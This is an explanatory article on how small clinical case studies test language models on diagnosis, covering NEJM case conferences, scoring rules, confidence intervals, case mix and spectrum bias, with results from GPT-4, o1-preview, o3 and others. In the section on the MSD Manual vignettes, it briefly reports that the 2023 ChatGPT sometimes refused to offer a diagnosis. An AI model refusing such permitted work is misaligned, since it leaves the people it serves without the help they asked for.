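# Small-sample clinical case evaluations of language models and their limits of generalisation

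## How a small clinical case study works and where the method came from

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text in reply to text. Doctors began testing them on medical diagnosis soon after ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022. In one common kind of test, researchers collect a few dozen clinical cases, each a written account of a real or invented patient. They give each case to the model, ask what is wrong with the patient, and count how often the answer is right. The result is a percentage for one model on one set of cases. Problems arise when people apply that percentage to harder or easier cases, a newer model, or a patient in a waiting room, or use it to claim that the model reasons like a doctor.

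### One study, step by step

Suppose a team wants to know how well a chatbot handles difficult diagnoses. It first picks a series, say all 50 cases that one journal printed in a certain section over two years. Taking the whole series keeps the team from choosing cases that happen to suit the model. The team then excludes 10 cases that concern treatment, are too long for the model to take in at once, or depend on a photograph that the team does not plan to supply, which leaves 40. Each exclusion is reasonable but narrows the result, which now holds only for shorter cases that a reader can solve from text.

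A published case contains its own answer, so the team deletes everything from the point where the discussion of the diagnosis begins. Here is a short invented case after the cut:

> A 46-year-old farmer has had five weeks of fever that comes and goes, with drenching sweats, low back pain and a swollen testicle. He drinks unpasteurised goat's milk. Routine blood cultures show no growth after two days.

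In the deleted part, an antibody test and a longer culture showed brucellosis, an infection people catch from livestock and raw milk. The study therefore treats brucellosis as the correct answer, or reference diagnosis.

The team also writes a prompt, the instruction that goes to the model with every case. It might ask for the ten conditions most likely to explain the patient's findings, in order of likelihood. Doctors call such a list a differential diagnosis. It helps to test the wording on spare cases beforehand and to start a new chat for each patient so that nothing carries over from the last one. Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman (2023) did both in *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge*, an early test of OpenAI's GPT-4.

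A run is one pass of one model through one case. Many studies do only one run per case, so they cannot show whether the chatbot would answer the same prompt differently the next time. Bridges, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems*, put 201 cases through ChatGPT-4 five times with identical prompts. The share of cases with the correct diagnosis among the first ten suggestions stayed between 69% and 72%, but the rank of the correct diagnosis in individual cases often changed. In the second run it was higher than in the first for 64 cases, lower for 58, and the same for 79.

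Suppose the model's list for the farmer begins with tuberculosis, brucellosis, an infected heart valve and lymphoma, in that order. The case is a miss on top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the first-ranked diagnosis is the reference diagnosis (here, brucellosis). It is a hit on inclusion accuracy, the share in which the reference diagnosis appears anywhere in the list. Some teams instead use the Bond score, a graded scale named after the first author of a 2012 comparison of diagnostic programs. It runs from 0 (nothing close) to 5 (the list contains the exact diagnosis), with no score of 1. The farmer's list scores 5, as it would if brucellosis were ranked first.

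Scores in the middle of the scale require judgment. If the list had left out brucellosis but named Q fever, another infection from livestock, a grader would have to decide whether that was very close (4), closely related and possibly helpful (3), or related but unlikely to help (2). Reasonable doctors will differ on this, so usually two grade separately and a third settles their disagreements. List length also affects the score, because a model that offers ten diagnoses has more chances to include the right one than a doctor who writes down three.

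Finally, the team counts the results. Suppose the model put the reference diagnosis first in 14 of the 40 cases (35%) and somewhere in its list in 24 (60%). Another 40 cases from the same source would have given somewhat different figures, so a careful team reports a confidence interval with each one. This is a range computed from the sample by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The true value here is the rate the model would reach over an unlimited number of cases of the same kind. For 24 out of 40, the 95% interval runs from about 45% to about 74%. The interval accounts for chance variation in which cases were sampled, but not for how the model's performance might differ on other kinds of cases.

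Nobody can tell whether 60% is good without knowing how hard the cases were, so the team needs a comparison. It can recruit doctors to read the same 40 texts, or run an older diagnostic program on them. It can also look up what the doctors who treated the patients thought at the time, although those doctors saw the patients in person and had to decide which questions to ask. Bridges and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4 with Isabel Pro, a commercial program that searches a medical reference collection for diseases matching the patient's symptoms. Which one did better depends on whether the correct diagnosis has to be near the top of the list to be useful. With a plain prompt, ChatGPT-4 placed it among its first ten in 69% of the cases and Isabel Pro in 65%, but Isabel Pro found it at some rank in 175 of the 201 cases and ChatGPT-4 in 164.

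### Where the cases come from

Teams mostly draw on three kinds of material. The best-known is the diagnostic puzzle published in a journal, especially the clinicopathological conference (CPC) of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The journal prints the history of a difficult real case from Massachusetts General Hospital. An invited expert, called the discussant, works towards a diagnosis from the same facts that the reader has, and then a pathologist gives the confirmed answer. The format suits these evaluations well because the text can be cut just before the discussion begins and the model's answer can be compared with the discussant's.

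A vignette is a short case written or edited for teaching or testing. In the farmer's vignette, every detail is relevant to the diagnosis, whereas a real farmer would also have mentioned unrelated complaints. Vignettes are easy to adjust, and an author can write them about common diseases as readily as rare ones. Case reports are accounts that doctors write for medical journals after treating a patient whose illness was rare or took an unusual course. Their titles often reveal the diagnosis, so the team has more to remove.

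All three have much the same practical advantages. The answer is known, at least in the sense that the author or a pathologist has committed to one. Privacy is not a barrier, because the cases are either invented or already published. Hospital records do raise privacy and confidentiality concerns, which Kanjee and colleagues wanted addressed before anyone tested models on data from real encounters. However, a model may have seen the published cases, including their answers, in its training text. A few dozen cases are also few enough for doctors to grade by hand. Forty lists of ten diagnoses, each graded by two people, require 800 judgments for a single run of one model, and every further model or repeat adds 800 more. That workload is probably one of the main reasons the samples stay small.

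The team gives up control over the case mix, which is the blend of diseases, severities and presentations in the set. Editors choose puzzling cases and teachers choose instructive vignettes, whereas a clinic's patients aren't selected for either quality. This difference matters for diagnosis because of a short piece of probability theory that predates chatbots.

### Before language models

Ledley and Lusted (1959), in *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, gave the field its first widely influential theory. Fieschi and Gouvernet (1999), in *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, looked back on it forty years later and described a model in three steps. The first is logical. Given medical knowledge *E* and a patient's findings *G*, find the diagnoses *f* for which *E* → (*G* → *f*) holds, that is, those to which the findings lead if the medical knowledge is right. The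 second step orders the surviving diagnoses by probability, using Bayes' formula:

P(*f* | *G*) = P(*G* | *f*) × P(*f*) / P(*G*)

The left-hand side is the probability of the disease given the findings, which is what the doctor wants to know. P(*G* | *f*), the probability of the findings given the disease, is the kind of figure found in textbooks. P(*f*) is how common the disease is among this doctor's patients, and it changes with place, season and how patients reach the practice. The third step is to choose the action with the best expected result.

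A hypothetical calculation shows how much P(*f*) matters. Suppose findings like the farmer's are ten times as likely in people with brucellosis as in people without it. In a clinic where 1 in 100 patients with a long fever has brucellosis, the findings raise its probability to about 9%. In a region, or a collection of cases, where 30 in 100 have it, the same findings raise it to about 81%. "Brucellosis" is therefore a poor first answer in the first setting but an excellent one in the second, even for the same patient. A model's score on a case set thus depends partly on how well the diagnoses it tends to guess match how common they are in that set.

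Fieschi and Gouvernet also listed limitations of the 1959 model. It worked poorly for patients with two illnesses at once. More seriously, in their view, it took all the findings as given in a single step and ignored how a doctor obtains them. The typical case study has the same gap, because its prompt supplies details, such as the goat's milk, that somebody in real life had to think to ask about.

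Tests on actual cases followed quickly, and samples of a few dozen date from about the start of computer diagnosis. Lipkin, Engle and colleagues (1961), in *Digital Computer as Aid to Differential Diagnosis*, used a computer to compare the features of 20 blood diseases with data from 49 hospital cases.

The closest ancestor of the present studies came two decades later, with a test of INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program from the University of Pittsburgh that covered all of internal medicine. The program held profiles of more than 500 diseases. Each profile listed findings, with weights for how strongly the finding suggests the disease and how often the disease produces it. In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested the program on NEJM conferences, which they chose because the cases were hard and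 the write-ups were detailed enough for a computer to work from. They had already used many such cases to improve the program, so they took the test cases from 1969, a year from which they had never entered any.

The team reviewed 42 cases and used 19. They excluded the other 23 because each had at least one major diagnosis missing from the program's store of diseases, and they considered it unfair to test the program on a disease it could not name. The 19 patients had 43 major diagnoses in total. An answer counted as correct if the program or doctor stated it outright or placed it first in an unresolved list. Correct answers further down the list did not count, so this was close to a top-1 measure.

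| | Correct diagnoses (of 43) | Wrong diagnoses made |
|---|---|---|
| INTERNIST-1 | 25 | 11 |
| Hospital clinicians | 28 | 13 |
| Case discussants | 35 | 13 |

On these figures, the program came close to the clinicians who had looked after the patients but fell well behind the discussants. The exclusions limit what this result shows. They make sense if the aim is to test how well the program's procedure works on diseases it covers. But a hospital would have had to diagnose all 42 patients, and INTERNIST-1 could not have given a complete answer for more than half of them, however well its procedure worked.

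Miller and colleagues were unusually plain about the limits of their trial. They meant it to expose the program's strengths and weaknesses and to give a rough estimate of its skill. They wrote that such conferences should not be used to validate a program for clinical use. The next step they proposed, once the program had improved, was a prospective trial, which would enrol patients and follow them forward, compare the program with clinicians, and include cost and danger to the patient among its outcomes.

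By the 1990s doctors could buy diagnostic software. *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (Berner and colleagues, 1994) compared Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR on 105 summaries of challenging cases, which ten expert clinicians had written from actual patients. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, and no program scored best on every measure. On average, only 19% to 37% of a program's suggestions were relevant, and the programs missed more than half of the diagnoses that the experts had thought reasonable. But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not considered and found relevant when they saw them. This was the result most favourable to the software, and a study that counted only correct diagnoses would have missed it.

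For all of these older systems, someone had to translate the patient's case into the program's own vocabulary, which for INTERNIST-1 meant about 3,550 permitted findings. A language model accepts the case as the journal printed it, so a researcher can run the test in a chat window, without a trained operator or special software.

### How common these tests have become

*Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi et al., 2025) reviewed 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024. Only 5% used data from real patient care. The largest group, 44.5%, tested medical knowledge, for instance with licensing-exam questions, and 19.5% tested diagnosis. Almost all the studies (95.4%) measured accuracy, but only 1.2% examined calibration and uncertainty, which includes whether a model's confidence is higher when its answers are right. This information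 can help a doctor decide whether to trust a suggestion.

A later review, *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026), is about nine times as large. It used language models to help find and sort 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025.

| Type of study | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
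| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 23% |

Of the 1,048 studies with real patient data, 19 were prospective randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the new tool. These trials make up about one in 240 of all the studies. The 1,857 studies that used simulated scenarios also cover jobs other than diagnosis, such as explaining an illness to a patient, so that figure is not a count of small case studies, though it does show where most of the effort has gone. The use of real patient data rose from 5% to 23%, but the two teams sorted their studies by different methods, so the change in the field may be smaller than that.

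Chen and colleagues found that at least a quarter of the studies had samples below 30. The samples included exam questions, invented cases and patient records, so 30 does not mean the same thing in every study. The figure is best read as a sign that very small samples are common.

Single specialties show a similar pattern. The review *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (2025) covered 187 studies, of which 45 used real patient data and 94 used virtual patients or questions with no patient in them. The remaining 48 gave too little detail to tell where their data came from. Sixty-three of the 187 compared the model with ophthalmologists.

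Chen and colleagues collected 1,046 comparisons between language models and humans from across medicine. The models outperformed the humans in 33% of them, and the outcome depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the humans had.

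## Tests on journal puzzle cases

The best-known results on chatbots and diagnosis come from the NEJM conferences. An early study in 2023 tested one model on 70 cases. By 2025, researchers were testing more than a dozen models on several hundred cases.

### GPT-4 on 70 conferences

Kanjee and colleagues started with the 80 conferences that the journal published in 2021 and 2022. They excluded four because the case was not a diagnostic dilemma (some cases are about how to manage the patient) and six because the text was too long for a single chat. GPT-4 gave an average of nine diagnoses per case for the remaining 70.

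The model's first-ranked diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis in 27 of the 70 cases (39%). Its list included the reference diagnosis in 45 cases (64%), at an average rank of 2.5. With 70 cases, the 95% confidence interval around 64% runs from about 52% to 75%.

No doctors worked through the same texts, so GPT-4 could be compared only with older software. In a 2022 study, two diagnostic programs found the correct diagnosis in 58% to 68% of NEJM conferences. GPT-4 did about as well, although the two studies graded answers differently. Kanjee and colleagues considered the comparison favourable to GPT-4, citing its mean Bond score of 4.2, against 3.8 for an earlier version of one of those programs.

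Two of their examples show how graders use the Bond score when a list misses the exact diagnosis. One patient had an inflammation of part of the heart muscle caused by the bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes*. GPT-4's list began with Lyme carditis, a heart inflammation caused by a tick-borne bacterium, and included nine other conditions but not *Listeria*. It scored 4 (very close). Another patient had an infection with *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, which people catch from animals. GPT-4 listed skin infections with several other bacteria, two of them from animal exposure, and scored 3. Both lists include the right kind of illness but not the organism, so the difference between a 4 and a 3 depends on how helpful a grader thinks the near miss would have been. A list that scores 4 can still contain an important error, since ceftriaxone, a standard antibiotic for serious Lyme carditis, does not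 work against *Listeria*.

The two graders gave the same score to 46 of the 70 lists (66%), with a kappa of 0.57. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Kanjee and colleagues called this value moderate. Graders can more easily judge whether a list contains the exact diagnosis than whether a near miss would have helped, so the 64% is probably more reliable than the mean score.

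*Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* nearly repeated this test, with 75 cases from the same series. GPT-4 listed the reference diagnosis in 68% of them, and the older GPT-3.5 in 48%. GPT-4's inclusion accuracy therefore held up, but the researchers ran each case four times and collected about 15 different diagnoses from GPT-4, which gave it more chances than a list of nine. The two sets of cases also probably overlap, since at least one of the 75 dates from 2022. The ranking looks weaker than before, with the correct diagnosis among the first three in 42% of cases, whereas Kanjee and colleagues found it in first place in 39%.

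### A quiz with six options

Eriksen, Möller and Ryg used another kind of journal puzzle, the online case challenge, in their 2023 test in *NEJM AI*. Each challenge gives a patient's history and asks readers to vote for one of six diagnoses. According to Hagen's news account, *GPT-4 outperformed 99.98% of simulated human readers in diagnosing complex clinical cases*, the researchers took 38 challenges published between January 2017 and January 2023 and gave GPT-4 each one five times, with the full text and the six options. Fifteen of the challenges concerned infectious diseases. On average, GPT-4 picked the correct diagnosis in 21.8 cases (57%) and the journal's readers in 13.7 (36%).

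The 57% is not directly comparable with the conference results, where the model had to produce the diagnosis itself. Random guessing among the six options would get about 6 of the 38 cases right. Someone who knew the answer to 48% of the cases and guessed the rest would also average 57%.

The study became known for a more striking figure, that GPT-4 outperformed 99.98% of simulated readers. The researchers had 248,614 votes, totalled by case, but not individual readers' scores across all 38 cases, which they needed to rank GPT-4 among real readers. So they simulated 10,000 readers whose answers to each case followed the real vote. If 30% of voters had picked the correct option, each simulated reader had a 30% chance of getting that case right, regardless of how the same reader had done on the others.

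This procedure removes differences in skill. Every artificial reader has the same chance of solving a given case, so their totals cluster around the average of 13.7, and hardly any reach GPT-4's 21.8. Real readers differ in skill. If one voter in five were an experienced specialist who solved 70% of the cases, and the other four each solved 27.5%, the average would still be 36% and the vote counts could look the same. But nearly all the specialists, close to a fifth of the readers, would beat GPT-4.

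The researchers checked how much this assumption mattered by assuming instead that correct answers were concentrated in the same readers as much as possible. GPT-4 then did better than 72% of readers, according to Hagen, rather than 99.98%. Both figures come from the same votes, which cannot be used to check either assumption. Neither figure compares GPT-4 with doctors, because the researchers did not know how much medical skill the voters had.

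### Larger sets and newer models

One way to check a result from a small sample is to run more cases from the same series. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) did this in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. They tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, on all 143 conferences from 2021 to September 2024 that contained a differential diagnosis section. Two doctors graded the model's lists of possible diagnoses and agreed on 84% of them.

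o1-preview ranked the correct diagnosis first in 52% of cases and included it somewhere in its list in 78.3%, with an interval from 70.7% to 84.8%. When Brodeur and colleagues also counted lists with a very close or potentially helpful diagnosis, the figure rose to 97.9%. All three percentages describe the same 143 lists, so this experiment could be cited as evidence that o1-preview solves half of these cases or nearly all of them, depending on what counts as solving a case.

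GPT-4 had been tested on 70 of these conferences in 2023. On those 70, o1-preview's list contained the exact or a very close diagnosis in 88.6% of cases, against 72.9% for GPT-4. Because both models had the same cases, the difference cannot come from one model having easier ones. Compared case by case, o1-preview did better on 17, equally well on 48 and, despite its higher overall rate, worse on 5.

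The article also charts the performance of diagnostic programs and models tested on the conferences since 2012, and the line rises steeply. The first version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), explains that the systems were not all tested on the same conferences, which makes the chart weaker evidence. For a human comparison, the team used 101 cases on which an earlier study had tested doctors, and o1-preview ranked the correct diagnosis first, and included it in its top ten, more often than the doctors did.

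Google's researchers ran their own comparison with doctors on 302 conferences, using AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a model they had adapted for medical diagnosis. AMIE's first ten suggestions included the reference diagnosis in 59% of cases, compared with 34% for doctors working without help. According to NEJM Clinician, a commentary publication from the NEJM's publisher, AMIE received only the history of the illness while the doctors also saw test results, which would have favoured the doctors.

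AMIE's 59% is lower than the 64% that GPT-4 scored in Kanjee's test, but AMIE scored higher than GPT-4 when Google's team graded both models automatically on the same benchmark. Scores from two conference studies can differ by several points because of the cases and the grading, even when the format looks identical.

Buckley, Conci and colleagues used a still larger set in *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*. They gathered all 7,102 conferences the journal published from 1923 to February 2025 and built a ten-task benchmark called CPC-Bench. For the main diagnostic task, they used the 377 cases since 2015 that had a differential diagnosis section. OpenAI's o3 ranked the reference diagnosis first in 60% of them.

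| Model | Reference diagnosis in the first ten | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 84% | 80% to 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 78% | 74% to 82% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 69% | 64% to 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B (Meta) | 58% | 53% to 63% |

The 26-point gap between the best and worst of these models is a reason to distrust any statement about how well "chatbots" diagnose. The intervals are also much narrower than in the test on 70 cases. But grading on this scale had to be automated, so the team used another language model, GPT-4.1, to decide whether each list contained the correct diagnosis. Its grades matched doctors' grades on 86% of 1,467 lists graded for earlier studies. Sampling error is down to about four points either way, so the automatic grader's mistakes could matter more than the number of cases, unless they cancel out.

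Buckley and colleagues did not test doctors on the 377 cases. They cited results from 20 doctors in the earlier study of 302 conferences, who could search electronically. These doctors listed the correct diagnosis first in 24% of cases and in their top ten in 45%. Search had therefore raised the doctors' top-ten accuracy from 34% to about 45%, closing much of the gap with AMIE.

These results and the repeat on 75 cases make it unlikely that the 64% score in 2023 came from a chance selection of easy conferences. The comparison on the same 70 cases suggests that later scores are higher mainly because the models are better. However, all the cases in the series come from one hospital and follow one house style, and models do much worse on some other published puzzles.

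Yang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases*, collected 1,089 case reports from many journals, with 3,760 medical images. They gave the models each case in about five stages. The most accurate of the 15 models, a version of GPT-5, gave a completely correct diagnosis in 33.9% of cases. GPT-5 is newer than o3, so the lower score must come from the test, which differed in several ways at once. Nearly two thirds of the cases were from radiology, the models had to interpret the images, and partly correct answers did not count towards the 33.9%.

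Published results also lag behind model releases. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and *Science* published the results for it in April 2026, after newer models had replaced it. Readers looking for a current chatbot's score on the conferences will usually find a score for an earlier model.

### The discussants as a comparison

Most of the doctors in these comparisons were generalists. The journal's own discussants set a higher standard, because they are experts who prepare a case for an audience of colleagues. Buckley, Conci and colleagues built a program called CaBot and compared it directly with the discussants in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025, since revised). CaBot runs on o3, can search 1.6 million abstracts of medical papers, and writes a full discussion of the case.

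Five internal medicine doctors read pairs of discussions, one by CaBot and one by the published discussant, without knowing which was which. They identified the source correctly in 16 of 62 attempts. Random guessing would have given about 31, so the doctors seem to have noticed a difference but attributed it to the wrong source. They also rated CaBot higher on the quality of the differential diagnosis, the justification, the citations and how engaging the text was for learners.

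These marks concern how a discussion reads, and the team designed CaBot to read like a discussant. For every case, they gave it two published discussions of similar patients and told it to imitate their style. The experiment is good evidence that a program can write a persuasive discussion, but weaker evidence about who is right more often, because the readers judged the text without checking it against the confirmed diagnosis.

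### Asking for the clues

In all the conference tests so far, the model received the clues at once. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a Microsoft study, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) made the model ask for them. They converted 304 consecutive NEJM cases from 2017 to 2025 into an exercise that starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The model, or a doctor, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to give one final diagnosis.

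A second language model, the Gatekeeper, holds the case file and releases a finding only in answer to a specific request. If the player orders a test that the published case never mentions, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result. In early trials it replied "Not Available" instead, which revealed that the real doctors had not ordered that test. The Gatekeeper has access to the final diagnosis, so its invented results might hint at it. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its responses flagged eight as possibly problematic and judged that none revealed the diagnosis.

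A third model grades the final answer from 1 to 5, and 4 or above counts as correct. The system also adds up what the tests would have cost at a large American health provider, plus $300 for each visit to a doctor. This penalises a player who orders every test.

| | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
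| o3 with MAI-DxO, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests that would add little. The panel raised o3's accuracy only modestly, but its cheaper setting cut the cost by more than two thirds. In one case, the patient had swallowed hand sanitiser in hospital. Without the panel instructions, o3 pursued antibiotic toxicity as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. With them, it raised the possibility of hand sanitiser exposure early in its questioning and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

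The comparison with doctors depended most on how Microsoft set it up. Seventeen of the 21 doctors worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They worked alone and could not use search engines or other online medical sources, because the published answers are easy to find there. In practice, most of them would have referred such patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledged this and called the doctors' score a first-order approximation. The doctors also saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the models' figures in the table cover all 304. This difference did not help the models, which tended to do better on the 56.

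In the 1982 test of INTERNIST-1, the discussants got 81% of the major diagnoses right, though on different cases, under different rules and with time to prepare. Even with those differences, doctors' scores on one journal's puzzles ranged so widely, from 20% to 81%, that "better than doctors" means little unless we know which doctors were tested and what help they had.

### From a journal's cases to a clinic's

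Editors choose cases for the series because readers will learn from them, which favours rare diseases and common diseases that appeared in misleading ways. Each case also needs a confirmed diagnosis, which excludes the many patients who recover without one. Doctors then condense weeks of hospital records into a readable history, deciding which symptoms, dates and test results to include before a model sees the case. Brodeur and colleagues, who also ran an experiment on emergency patients, warned that this editing may make models look better than they would on messy clinical data.

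Researchers have given similar warnings about the conferences throughout. Kanjee and colleagues said the conferences were "best understood as diagnostic puzzles". *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark built on 300 of them, cautions against reading its results as performance in routine practice. The case mix alone can raise or lower a model's score, so these results don't establish that a model would do worse in a clinic.

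Suppose that cases come in two types, ordinary and puzzling. A program's overall accuracy is then a weighted average:

accuracy = (share of ordinary cases × accuracy on them) + (share of puzzling cases × accuracy on them)

In a hypothetical example, 5% of cases in a journal set are ordinary, compared with 95% in a clinic. Program A is good at everyday medicine. Program B tends to suggest rare diseases, which helps with puzzle cases but hurts with coughs and sore backs.

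| | Ordinary cases | Puzzling cases | Score on the journal set | Score in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 90% | 50% | 52% | 88% |
| Program B | 40% | 60% | 59% | 41% |

Program A's journal score of 52% is 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 50%, and its clinic score uses the same two accuracies with the weights exchanged. A does far better in the clinic than in the journal, while B does worse. B scores higher than A on the journal set, so a hospital that chose between them by that score would choose the wrong one. Adding more puzzle cases would not help, because the hospital needs to know each program's accuracy on ordinary cases, and a puzzle set contains hardly any.

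The calculation assumes that a program's accuracy on each type of case stays the same wherever the case turns up, which is often untrue. Patients with the same disease come to a clinic earlier, with milder symptoms and fewer test results, than patients who end up in a journal. When the patients in a study differ in severity or presentation from those who will take a test in practice, the test can look better or worse than it should. Medical researchers call this error spectrum bias.

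CPC-Bench gives a rough measure of how much the accumulated information helps. Buckley and colleagues split each conference into successive events in the patient's illness, such as the months at home before admission, and asked for a diagnosis after each. With only the first event, o3 listed the correct diagnosis among its candidates in 27% of cases. This share had risen by 29 percentage points by the fifth event and reached 84% with the full presentation. The patients and diseases were the same throughout, so the improvement came from the information the doctors had gathered along the way.

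Edited cases can also give subtler hints. A line such as "there was no lymphadenopathy" (no swollen lymph nodes) shows that a doctor thought the lymph nodes worth checking. When Buckley and colleagues removed such normal findings, accuracy for the first-ranked diagnosis fell by only 2 to 3 points on average, so most of the useful information is evidently in the abnormal findings.

Journal puzzle cases include no healthy people. Nori and colleagues pointed out that none of their 304 patients was well or had a harmless complaint, so they could not measure false positives, where a program diagnoses a disease the patient does not have. On such a set, a program that suggests a serious disease for every patient is not penalised. In general practice, it would send many people for scans and biopsies they did not need.

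The mismatch should be smaller for patients who resemble the puzzles. The Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research programme, takes patients who remain undiagnosed after extensive investigation. In the revised version of their paper, Buckley and colleagues gave CaBot, updated to run on GPT-5.4, the referral letters for 72 such patients. It named the specific diagnosis or the responsible gene in 46 cases (64%) and put it first in 35 (49%).

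The network had established a diagnosis through its own evaluation for only 26 of the 72 patients, and CaBot named it in 13 of them. For the other 46, the reference diagnosis was the network's leading suspicion after a review of the records. Some letters already mentioned the diagnosis. In a subset of 26 cases where the letter did not, CaBot named the diagnosis or gene in eight (31%). Eight correct leads could still help doctors who have run out of ideas, provided that following up the wrong suggestions for the other 18 does not burden those patients too much.

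## Tests on teaching vignettes worked through in stages

Each conference in the NEJM series leads up to a single question, the diagnosis. Many teaching vignettes have questions at several stages. The student reads about the symptoms and decides which diseases are possible, then chooses tests, sees the results, names the disease and picks a treatment. Researchers who give such a vignette to a chatbot can score each step. The diseases also tend to look more typical than in the NEJM cases, because the vignettes' writers want to teach the usual presentation.

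### ChatGPT on 36 vignettes

The *MSD Manual*, a medical reference work from the drug company Merck Sharp & Dohme, offers interactive cases on its website. In *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, Rao, Pang and colleagues (2023) gave all 36 cases then online to the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. They opened a new chat for each case and pasted in the text and questions in the manual's order, so ChatGPT could draw on everything earlier in the conversation. Three people did this separately, giving three answers to every question. The team left out questions about images because ChatGPT could not see them.

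The manual's questions ask the reader to select all the options that apply. Here is an invented one:

> A 58-year-old woman has had sharp chest pain and shortness of breath since this morning. She took a long flight last week. Which of these could explain her symptoms? Blood clot in the lung; heart attack; collapsed lung; pneumonia; inflammation around the heart; tear in the aorta; kidney stone; gout.

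The answer key has the first six ticked and the last two blank. Rao and colleagues scored ChatGPT on all eight decisions, giving it a point for each one that agreed with the key. If its only mistake had been to leave out the tear in the aorta, it would have scored seven out of eight, or 88%.

| Type of question | Decisions correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 71.7% | 69.3% to 74.1% |
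| Differential diagnosis | 60.3% | 54.2% to 66.6% |
| Final diagnosis | 76.9% | 67.8% to 86.1% |

ChatGPT's 60% on differential diagnosis is a weak result, because guessing at random on each option would get about half the decisions right. ChatGPT sometimes refused to offer a diagnosis, which may have lowered its score. On the later questions it recommended some unnecessary tests and treatments, and when prescribing, it was more likely to get the dose wrong than the drug.

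The model scored highest (83.8%) on a vignette about a 28-year-old man with testicular cancer and lowest (55.9%) on one about a 31-year-old woman whose headaches came from a phaeochromocytoma, a rare adrenal tumour. Rao and colleagues saw a possible link between accuracy and how common the disease is, though two vignettes are weak evidence for one. The patient's age and gender and the urgency of the case made no detectable difference.

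The researchers attributed the rise of almost 17 points between differential and final diagnosis to the extra information, since the final question comes after the test results. That is plausible, and Buckley and colleagues later saw a similar rise on the NEJM conferences, where they asked for the same thing at every stage. In the MSD vignettes, however, the task changes too. The model first has to judge a whole list of diseases and later has to give a single disease, so some of the 17 points may come from the change of task.

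The point system also makes 76.9% hard to compare with the top-1 accuracies from the conferences. Suppose a final-diagnosis question lists five diseases and ChatGPT ticks a wrong one instead of the right one. It gets those two decisions wrong but still scores 60% for correctly leaving the other three blank.

### Twenty-one models and a failure rate above 80%

Three years later, a largely new team that included three of the same researchers repeated the exercise on a larger scale. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and xAI on 29 vignettes from the manual's January 2025 update. They ran every vignette three times per model, with web search and optional reasoning settings switched off. The 16,254 responses they collected work out at 258 questions, or about nine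 per vignette, so the large total comes from only 29 invented patients.

Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the research, announced the results in *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*. According to the announcement, every model reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The second figure was widely repeated. The journal article describes the failure rate slightly more cautiously, as "often exceeding 0.80".

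Chatbots improved between 2023 and 2026, even though their reported results went from 60% right to more than 80% wrong. The 2023 study gave partial credit for partly correct answers. When the 2026 answers are scored the same way, the models' accuracy on the differential questions is around 75%, according to an article on the physician Peter Attia's website.

The 80% comes from a stricter scoring rule. Rao and colleagues defined the failure rate as the share of questions on which a model left out any correct option or included any incorrect one. For the woman with chest pain, the answer that leaves out only the tear in the aorta scores 88% under the 2023 rule but fails under this one.

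Small error rates on individual options add up quickly under an all-or-nothing rule. Suppose a question has eight options and a model judges each correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all eight right is 0.8^8, or about 17%, so it would fail about 83% of such questions.

| Chance of judging one option correctly | Fully correct with 4 options | Fully correct with 8 options |
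|---|---|---|
| 75% | 32% | 10% |
| 80% | 41% | 17% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% |

A model would have to get about 92% of its decisions right to pass half of the eight-option questions. By the same arithmetic, the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which got 60% of its decisions right, would have passed about 2% of them.

Real mistakes are not independent. A model that misreads a case will often get several options wrong together, so its errors fall in fewer questions and the table probably overstates the failure rate somewhat. Still, the table shows that the same answers can easily have an accuracy of around 75% and a failure rate above 80%.

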